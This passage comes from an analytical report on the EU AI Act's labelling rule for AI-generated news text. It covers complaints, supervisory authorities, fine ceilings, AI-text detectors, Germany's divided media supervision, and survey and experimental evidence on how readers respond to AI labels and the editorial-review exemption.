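For the same reason, the researchers will not allege that any outlet has broken the law. An article may lawfully lack a label because a person wrote it, its subject falls outside the rule, or the exemption applies. The researchers will therefore write that they observed no disclosure in the material they sampled. They will call AI material unlabelled only if the outlet has said that AI generated it. A label is equally weak evidence of poor oversight, since a Belgian magazine may label an article that two editors have checked.

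This restraint is fair to the outlets, but it means the study cannot show whether newspapers obey the rule. A newsroom that reviews every AI draft and one that reviews none could have identical entries in the public audit if neither displays a label. Their interview answers might differ, but only if the newsroom that reviews none took part and was candid.

### What readers see and what newsrooms describe

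If an online newspaper article has no label, readers cannot tell whether AI was involved or who checked its work. A published policy helps a little if readers find it. dpa's rule that a journalist must verify every AI-assisted version is much more specific than a promise of "human oversight", so a reader or customer can ask whether a journalist verified a particular summary.

The policies and interviews also describe the same work differently. Under the policies, an editor reads, verifies and approves, while the managers interviewed describe crowded schedules, tired reviewers and sources that nobody opens. Both can be accurate, because policies describe what staff should do and interviewees are more likely to mention the days when it is difficult. But the interviewees seldom work for the organisations whose policies are public, so their remarks are not evidence that dpa or France Médias Monde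 neglects its own rules.

Even a newsroom's own records may not show later whether AI was used on a text. ORF requires staff to tell its archive about AI-generated material in video and audio, including material that needs no label. They must supply the time codes, the kind of change and the AI models used. This archive rule does not mention text. If a reader asked two years later whether AI had shortened an article, the editor might have to answer from memory.

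## Supervision, complaints and fines

The EU enforces the text rule through the system it uses for unsafe products. Article 74 of the AI Act extends the EU's regulation on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems. A newspaper that leaves out a required label therefore has to deal with a market surveillance authority, even if the AI software works properly. Some of the authority's usual measures, such as withdrawing a product from sale, are of little use against a news article.

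### Who enforces the text rule

National authorities supervise almost all publishers. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and must choose one as its single point of contact, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. Some states were late in setting up national supervision, and recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus lists these delays as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

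The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rule against EU institutions, agencies and bodies. If the European Court of Auditors published an unreviewed, unlabelled AI summary of an audit, a complaint about it would go to the Supervisor.

The AI Office supervises only AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Its authority covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's company group. A newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT therefore stays under its national authority, while the AI Office checks whether OpenAI marks the output. If Google used its own model to write and publish a news page, the AI Office would supervise both its duty to mark the output and its duty to disclose that the text is AI-generated. A national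 authority that suspects an infringement in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

### From a reader's complaint to a decision

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a subscriber or have suffered harm, so a rival newspaper could complain. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation or set a deadline for a decision. The authority can also act without a complaint.

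Suppose a German regional newspaper publishes an unlabelled online article about a hospital merger, and a reader finds that a doctor quoted in it does not exist. The reader can complain to the Federal Network Agency, which became Germany's central complaints point for the AI Act on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), Germany's implementing law, requires the agency to forward the complaint to the competent authority and tell the reader which one that is. Under the law, complaints should be precise and reasoned, so the reader should send a copy of the article and explain why they suspect AI was used. The invented doctor is a good reason to suspect AI but not proof, since people have invented quotations too.

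The competent authority can demand documents and information, inspect premises and open a formal investigation. In Germany it can enter business premises only during normal working hours, unless there is an urgent danger to public safety. A letter to the publisher should be enough in most cases.

If the newspaper replies that no AI system wrote or altered the text, the authority has to decide whether to believe it. If the newspaper admits using AI but relies on the exemption, it has to show that someone reviewed or controlled this particular article and that someone held editorial responsibility. The imprint will usually identify who was responsible. As evidence of the review, the newspaper could provide the editor's role, the sources she used, the time of approval and a version history showing that AI made no substantive changes afterwards.

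The invented doctor makes the newspaper's position harder to defend. Human review includes checking facts, and a reviewer who tried to phone the doctor would have found the problem. But reviewers miss errors, so a false quotation does not prove that nobody reviewed the article. The authority would do better to ask what the editor checked than to infer this from the mistake.

The Act does not expressly assign the burden of proof. The European Commission expects publishers outside the Code to demonstrate how they comply. At least in Germany, however, the authority would normally have to prove the infringement before imposing a fine, because the implementing law applies the rules of criminal procedure to fine proceedings. A newspaper without records might therefore avoid a fine even if it failed to convince the authority that it had reviewed the article.

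A publisher that invents a review afterwards risks a separate penalty, because the Act penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request. Staff may also contradict the publisher, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. A sub-editor who knows that the night desk approves AI-generated reports without reading them can probably give the authority better evidence than any outsider.

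If the authority finds an infringement, it may impose a fine, but member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. For a single article, an order to add the label may be enough. The Act's stricter procedure, which allows at most 15 working days to correct the fault, covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and one missing label would rarely meet that test.

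### What AI-text detectors can prove

An authority that doubts a publisher's denial might use an AI-text detector, software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Unlike the watermark detectors that AI companies offer, it needs no secret key and works on text from any system. However, it has less evidence to work with, because it can only compare the text with patterns it has learned.

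The Media and Journalism Research Center, which avoids detectors in its newsroom study, gives no error rates for them. An authority would need to know what share of AI-written texts a detector misses and what share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Both rates should come from tests on material similar to the texts being checked. A rate measured on long English essays is a poor guide to short Romanian news reports that an editor has revised, and one measured on last year's AI models may not hold for this year's.

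An authority can estimate how often a detector raises false alarms by running it on a newspaper's old articles. Those from 2019 are almost certainly human-written, because newsrooms did not yet have chatbots that could write them. Suppose the detector flags 4 of 400 articles from 2019, or 1%. The true false-alarm rate is then plausibly between about 0.3% and 2.5%. If the detector flags 60 of 400 recent articles from the same newspaper, false alarms would account for about 4 of these, or about 10 at the upper end of the range. Unless the newspaper's style has changed a great deal since 2019, this is strong evidence that it publishes AI-written text.

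The same result is much weaker evidence about any one article. If about 4 of the 60 flagged articles are false alarms, about one accusation in 15 is wrong, and the detector does not show which. False alarms could also cluster in formulaic reports on share prices or the weather, because whatever misleads the detector in one report will probably mislead it in similar ones.

An authority can therefore use detectors to help choose which publishers to question, but it should not fine a publisher on detector results alone. Neither detectors nor watermarks show whether an editor checked the text, so the authority has to learn that from the newsroom's records and staff.

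### How high the fines can go

The maximum fine for breaking the text rule is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is whichever is lower. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME category. Under EU recommendations, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

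The Commission's guidelines do not yet reflect this change. Under point 152, the lower ceiling applies only to SMEs, though authorities should consider the interests of small mid-caps. A publisher with 400 employees and €120 million in turnover could conclude from the guidelines that it risks a fine of up to €15 million, but the amended Act limits the fine to €3.6 million.

The table shows the maximum fines for four imaginary publishers. The last column covers fines for misleading an authority, which are limited to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

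| Publisher | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum for breaking the text rule | Maximum for a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large media group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| Large publisher | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Small publisher | €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 | €40,000 |

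For a large company, 3% of turnover exceeds the fixed sum of €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million. Below that level, the fixed sum can be a much larger share of turnover. The €300 million publisher could be fined up to 5% of its turnover, compared with 3% for the €2 billion group. The ceiling also rises sharply when a publisher outgrows the small mid-cap category, from €4.5 million at €150 million in turnover to €15 million soon afterwards.

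A small newspaper that belongs to a large group may not qualify for the lower ceiling on fines, because the EU's definition of an SME takes account of the companies that own or control the business. A local title with €4 million in turnover may therefore count as part of a much bigger enterprise.

These figures are maximums, and the fine in an ordinary case should be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the publisher acted intentionally, and whether it cooperated or reported the problem itself. Compliance with the Code can also reduce a fine. A newspaper that forgot one label and added it the same day should be fined much less than a site that published thousands of unreviewed AI articles to save money and hid their origin.

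EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine its own public bodies, and Germany has ruled out such fines. If a German city publishes unlabelled AI text about its budget, the authority can order it to comply but cannot fine it. The exclusion may also cover Germany's public broadcasters, which are institutions under public law. If it does, authorities could fine a private newspaper but not a public broadcaster for the same conduct.

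### Germany's divided supervision

Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before the text rule and almost a year after the country's deadline for naming its authorities. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, supervises the AI Act unless the law says otherwise.

The law makes an exception for journalism, so the authority that handles a missing label depends on the publisher. Under section 2(8), authorities designated by the federal states supervise media service providers, as defined in the EMFA, when they use AI to produce or distribute media services for journalistic or advertising purposes. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, has its own supervisory rules.

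| Publisher of the unlabelled AI text | Supervisor in Germany | Fine possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or private news site | Authority designated under state law | Yes |
| Listed company, in a sustainability report | Federal Network Agency | Yes |
| Think tank or campaign group, in a policy paper | Federal Network Agency | Yes |
| City council, on its website | Authority designated under state law | No |
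| Federal weather service, in a storm warning | Federal Network Agency | No |

Under the federal law, the states name the media authorities. In the consultation on the draft law, the states wanted to appoint their media regulators, which already supervise private broadcasting and enforce some transparency rules online. Vaunet, an association of private media companies, agreed, according to the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz. A press council can judge an article under its own code of ethics but cannot impose the Act's fines.

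Because authorities in 16 states apply the rule, two newspapers could receive different answers to the same question, such as whether an editor's two-minute check counts as review. The law creates a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency to work towards uniform answers to general legal questions. The centre can set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities for this purpose, but the law does not give it power to overrule a state authority's decision on a newspaper.

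The federal government has mainly passed on the EU's guidance. Its *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* says that certain AI texts that inform the public now need a label. It lists the Commission's guidelines, the Code, the FAQ and the icons, and refers readers to the Federal Network Agency's website for more. That agency does not supervise journalism, although it can forward a complaint.

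### Austria, Hungary and Romania

Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, RTR, held a webinar on Article 50 on 2 July 2026, before the article applied (RTR, 2026). It covered the duties of providers and deployers and the different starting dates. The webinar is useful for Austrian newsrooms, but it does not show who would decide a complaint against a newspaper, because a regulator can offer training without having the power to fine anyone.

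MJRC has not yet reported which authority supervises the text rule in Hungary and Romania, or how readers there can complain. For now, they can start with their national single point of contact, since the Commission has to publish a list of these contacts.

It may be some time before anyone knows how often authorities enforce the rule. The Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on infringements, including the names of the parties and any penalties. Member states only have to report their national fines to the Commission once a year. A complaint about a newspaper could therefore end in a warning or a small fine that the public never hears about. After four months, a lack of well-known cases would be weak evidence that publishers comply, or even that nobody has complained.

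### State authorities in the newsroom

To check whether the exemption applies, an authority has to ask how an editor handled a text. The Nordic journalists' unions objected to this after seeing the first draft of the Code. The German states raised a related objection to their federal government's draft law, which would have made the Federal Network Agency responsible for media as well. They argued that the constitution requires media supervision to be independent of the state, and that the agency takes instructions from the government. They called the text rule a "genuinely media-related" provision because it covers texts that aim to influence public opinion.

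The states were also defending their own powers, because the German constitution makes them responsible for media regulation. Their argument is still good, because a government that dislikes a newspaper's reporting on a minister could otherwise influence the agency that decides whether to demand the newspaper's drafts. The draft law mentioned the states' powers only in its explanatory notes, and the final law moved the protection into section 2(8).

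Section 2(8) gives German newspapers a more suitable supervisor for the AI Act, but the state authorities have the same investigative powers as the Federal Network Agency, including the power to enter premises. EMR's *KI-VO und DSGVO* (2026), a set of slides on media companies' use of AI, points out that the AI Act contains no media privilege. Data protection law has one, which covers research, publication and archiving for journalistic purposes.

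The carve-out also does not cover government critics that are not media companies. A campaign group that publishes an AI-written report on police violence falls under the Federal Network Agency. The law creates an independent chamber within the agency that takes no instructions, but the chamber handles only certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in law enforcement, and not the text rule.

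The Act has some safeguards. Authorities must act independently and impartially, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. They must keep business secrets and other protected information confidential. Publishers can challenge fines in court. However, the Act's list of protected information does not mention journalists' sources. The duty to act impartially also protects a newspaper less if the authority is part of a ministry than if it is an independent regulator.

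German law offers better protection for sources. Criminal procedure law lets journalists refuse to identify their sources, and the implementing law applies this to fine proceedings, so a private newspaper can rely on it there. It is less clear how far this helps earlier, when the authority has only asked for information and has not begun to consider a fine. The implementing law itself mentions source protection only for data held by public bodies, and even there it allows exceptions.

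Much will depend on what authorities ask for first. In the hospital case, the authority could begin by asking who reviewed the article, when, and against what kind of sources. The newspaper could answer these questions without handing over a draft or naming an informant. The authority would have a good reason to ask for more only if the answer was implausible or an employee contradicted it. Even then, the newspaper could black out names before sending anything.

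## What disclosure does for readers

The text rule is meant to let readers recognise AI-generated content. The European Commission, drawing on recitals 132 to 136 of the Act, expects this to help readers make informed decisions, and so reduce deception and protect trust in information.

Readers may overlook an AI label, or notice it and distrust an article that is correct. They may also assume a journalist wrote an unlabelled article when AI wrote it and an editor checked it.

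Piasecki and colleagues doubt that the legislature had a clear aim for text, since the rule applies whether or not an article is deceptive. They consider whether it is meant to respect people's right to know, help them judge what to trust, or enable them to act. They think it mainly serves the right to know, because a bare label gives readers too little information to judge an article and the Act gives them hardly any rights to use against it.

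### What readers say they want

Piasecki and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam compared Article 50 with what Dutch news readers want. In an experiment within a larger survey, 227 people each saw one invented headline, about either a donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration. A note said that either a human journalist or AI had written the article. Participants then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

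Of all participants, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news instead of a journalist and nobody had told them. Only 21.5% disagreed. With a sample of this size, the true share who would agree is probably between about 54% and 67%. The answers did not differ significantly between the two topics.

The researchers concluded that the exemption is "contrary to the interests of the audience", because people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the text. They would exempt a publisher from disclosure only if a journalist had changed the AI draft so much that it no longer counted as AI-generated, and they would not accept fact-checking alone.

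The survey question does not fully support that conclusion, because it did not mention an editor. Some respondents may have imagined an article produced without human involvement, and they might feel differently about one that a journalist had checked. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025) told the group working on the Code, in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2*, that the exemption does not match citizens' needs. But their evidence was mainly the same Amsterdam study, which Helberger co-wrote, so it has the same weakness.

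Most respondents in the study also wanted to know about AI, but they were less interested in acting on that knowledge than the study suggests. It reports "moderately high agreement" with wanting to filter out news from a given source, based on an average score of 3.85. The study treats 3 as the midpoint, but the scale runs from 1 to 7, so the midpoint is 4 and the average respondent leaned slightly against filtering. About 38% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation, and 30% wanted more information about how it produced the news.

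Larger surveys give a better idea of how much human involvement matters to people. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. This rose to 21% when a person controlled the process, according to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*. *What the public wants*, a summary for newsrooms, gives a figure of 62% for news made entirely by people, which is 41 percentage points higher.

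*Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that the survey figure for fully AI-made news was 12% in 2026, the same as in 2024. Over the same period, weekly use of AI systems in the original six countries rose from 18% to 51%. Many people evidently like using AI themselves but don't want it to make their news. These preferences are largely compatible, since *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that people use these systems mainly because they are quick and easy. Only 21% of respondents said they used them because the information was more reliable than elsewhere.

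Simon, who co-wrote both surveys, also reports that 24% of respondents in 2026 had seen an AI label in the previous week. This figure does not measure the effect of the text rule, because only three of the nine countries in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) are in the EU (Denmark, Finland and France), and the labels people remembered could have been on pictures or on articles that an editor had reviewed. The figure is also hard to compare with 2025, when the researchers reported the share of people who saw labels daily, which ranged from 6% in the United Kingdom to 33% in Japan.

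### What a label changes

The most reliable estimate of a label's effect comes from a British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). It surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses, so its results represent the population better than those from volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. Half of them saw a version that ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and an "AI" icon.

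The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, roughly as if one reader in six had rated it one point lower and the rest had not changed their ratings. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Both effects are small but statistically significant.

The label made readers slightly more sceptical of the article but had no detectable effect on their support for the policy it described. This matters because the rule aims to reduce manipulation. Views on basic income may be too settled for one article to change. However, interface's *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* cites a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper whose title reports the same pattern, that labelling messages as AI-generated "does not reduce their persuasive effects". A label therefore probably gives readers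 too little protection against a one-sided article.

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. They first told some participants what generative AI was and that news media had started using it. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was roughly 0.08 points for these participants, compared with 0.24 for the others (calculated from the reported average and the difference between the groups). The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity caused part of the distrust. If so, the effect may be smaller now, although the unchanged 12% in the Reuters Institute's surveys is a reason to doubt it.

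The British label also came at the end of the article, whereas the EU's text rule requires disclosure before people start reading. A label at the top could have a larger effect, because people would read the whole article with it in mind. The British label also named ChatGPT, so some of the reaction may have been to that product.

Other experiments mostly point in the same direction. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Altay and Gilardi in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it. A label with this effect does not help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

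*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments outside news, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. The paper also mentions an older experiment on news in which people preferred articles they believed a person had written, even where the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility without a label.

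The Amsterdam experiment is a partial exception. The AI label did not significantly change whether people would share, discuss, pay for or report the article. It reduced trust in the source and the information only for the headline about immigration. But each group had fewer than 60 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the British one.

### When the label mentions an editor

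In a laboratory experiment in the Netherlands, Prajod and colleagues tested a label that mentions human review. They recruited 40 people from around a research institute and gave them short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written from real news reports. Everyone first read four articles without a label. One group then read eight articles with a one-line label, and the other read eight with a detailed label.

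For articles that AI had mostly written, the one-line label was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed label described AI's part in drafting and writing, stated that human editors had reviewed the final version, and gave an email address for reporting errors. Articles with lighter AI editing had milder versions of both.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label, including human review |
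|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Mentioning the editors in the detailed label did not increase trust. For articles that AI had largely written, 22% of the group with the detailed label would subscribe, compared with 38% of the group with the short one. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so that difference could easily be chance. The detailed label also contained much more than the statement about review, and its account of AI drafting the story may have put people off, so the experiment cannot show how readers would react to a short label such as "Written with AI and checked by an editor".

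The results are somewhat reassuring for political journalism, the text rule's main focus. Trust in the political articles barely changed under either label, and it fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with the detailed label. In the Amsterdam study, however, trust fell only for the political headline, so the effect of topic remains unclear.

The extra source-checking does not prove that labels make people read more critically. Participants had to use tokens to see a source and believed that their supply was limited, so they may have saved tokens during the unlabelled articles, which always came first. Asked why they had checked a source, 22 participants mentioned interest in the topic and only four mentioned AI.

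The interviews also give reason to doubt that lower trust is a failure. Of the 34 people in the final analysis, 22 preferred the detailed label, even though it was associated with fewer subscriptions. Twelve gave AI involvement as a reason for not subscribing. If someone learns that AI wrote most of an outlet's articles and decides not to pay for them, the label has helped that person make an informed decision. The publisher loses revenue, which the rule does not aim to protect.

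More basically, people miss labels. The researchers had told participants to read the label before each article, but six of the 40 said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, so the results describe only people who saw the labels. Ordinary readers get no such instruction and will presumably miss more of them.

### What readers make of unlabelled articles

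Readers who know that AI text needs a label, but do not know about the exemption, could reasonably assume that a person wrote all unlabelled text.

Research on misinformation warnings gives some support to this concern. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises the implied truth effect, in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one. The effect persisted even after researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked. If AI labels have the same effect, a website that illegally omits them would gain credibility because its competitors use them. AI-generated articles that go unlabelled because they were properly reviewed would gain credibility too. Their accuracy may justify it, but readers would still wrongly believe that a person wrote them.

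The effect may be weaker or absent for AI labels, however, because they don't warn that a text is false. Labels could also have the opposite effect and make people suspicious of everything. The same paper describes an experiment in which participants saw Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Describing a profile as AI-written reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. News sites that label some articles tell readers they are looking at such a mixture. Helberger and colleagues also cite research suggesting that labels on deepfakes make people less willing to share authentic news.

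The British experiment found no such general suspicion. People who saw the label were no more worried about online misinformation than those who did not. But each participant read only one article, so the experiment could not show how a label on one article affects the credibility of the next. A better test of the text rule would put three articles on one page: a labelled AI article that nobody had reviewed, an unlabelled AI article that an editor had checked, and an unlabelled article by a journalist. Researchers could then ask readers who they thought wrote each one and how much they trusted it.

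In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, an average of about 15% of respondents said they often or always suspected AI in news stories that had no label. The figure was 30% in Argentina and around 10% in Japan and the European countries surveyed. Most respondents thought they came across unlabelled AI content at least some of the time, so they do not treat a missing label as a guarantee that no AI was used. Participants in the laboratory experiment in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) proposed a "No AI used" label. This would distinguish an article written by a journalist from a reviewed AI draft, but a dishonest publisher could put it on AI text just as easily.

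### Whether the exemption serves readers

Critics argue that the exemption leaves readers uninformed about most AI use in professional news. This follows almost directly from the exemption's wording, because newsrooms with better checks need fewer labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* summarises research finding that people rarely recognise AI text without cues and experience, so readers cannot rely on their own judgement when labels are missing.

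Critics are also right that many readers want to know when news is made with AI. Prajod argues that the Act treats human oversight as making disclosure unnecessary, while readers may still want it. In the laboratory experiment, 24 of the 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news, though five of them doubted that authorities could enforce it. The participants were recruited around a research institute, so they are hardly typical, and they were not choosing between the present exemption and a universal label. The Reuters Institute provides better evidence for the critics. It found that most people remain uncomfortable with AI-made news even when a person controls the process. But people who are uncomfortable with AI can still prefer one clear statement of a newspaper's policy to a label on every article.

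Defenders of the exemption reply that labels can reduce trust in accurate reporting. This claim has the most experimental support of any in the debate, although the effect in the British study was small. In an article from Aarhus University about the Code, Anja Bechmann asks how labels can avoid creating distrust "unnecessarily". Some distrust of unreviewed AI articles is reasonable, given that the audit of American newspapers found invented claims far more often in articles classified as AI-generated. An article whose facts an editor has properly checked does not deserve the same distrust, and under the exemption it needs no label. The exemption also covers poorly checked articles, as long as the check meets the legal minimum.

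Defenders also say that accountability matters more than the tool. This is doubtful as a description of what readers care about, since having a person in control made only a modest difference to their comfort. It is more convincing as a claim about what protects them. An editor can remove a false figure before publication, which a label cannot do, and an injured person can sue the responsible publisher. Labels also apparently do little to weaken a persuasive argument. However, readers have to trust that the editor has done the work.

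Defenders can also point to how people interpret labels. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, report that a generic "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI produced everything. Altay and Gilardi likewise found that people imagined full automation without human supervision. That assumption will often be close to the truth for articles that the text rule requires publishers to label, because either nobody reviewed the text or nobody took responsibility for it. If newspapers had to put the same label on every reviewed AI draft, readers would misjudge many more articles.

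This argument works against a label with the same wording on every article, but it does not rule out one that explains what AI did and who checked the result. Prajod and colleagues came closest to testing such a label, and their participants mostly liked it but were less willing to subscribe. Publishers therefore have little commercial reason to adopt such labels voluntarily, even if readers would find them useful.

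A general statement covering the whole outlet might meet some of the demand for disclosure with fewer drawbacks than article labels. Participants in the laboratory experiment suggested one, and earlier research summarised by Prajod and colleagues found that audiences preferred general statements to article labels for routine AI tasks. Readers could not learn from such a statement whether AI drafted a particular article, so it would not satisfy those who consider it their right to know. They could at least learn that AI may have written an article that has no label.
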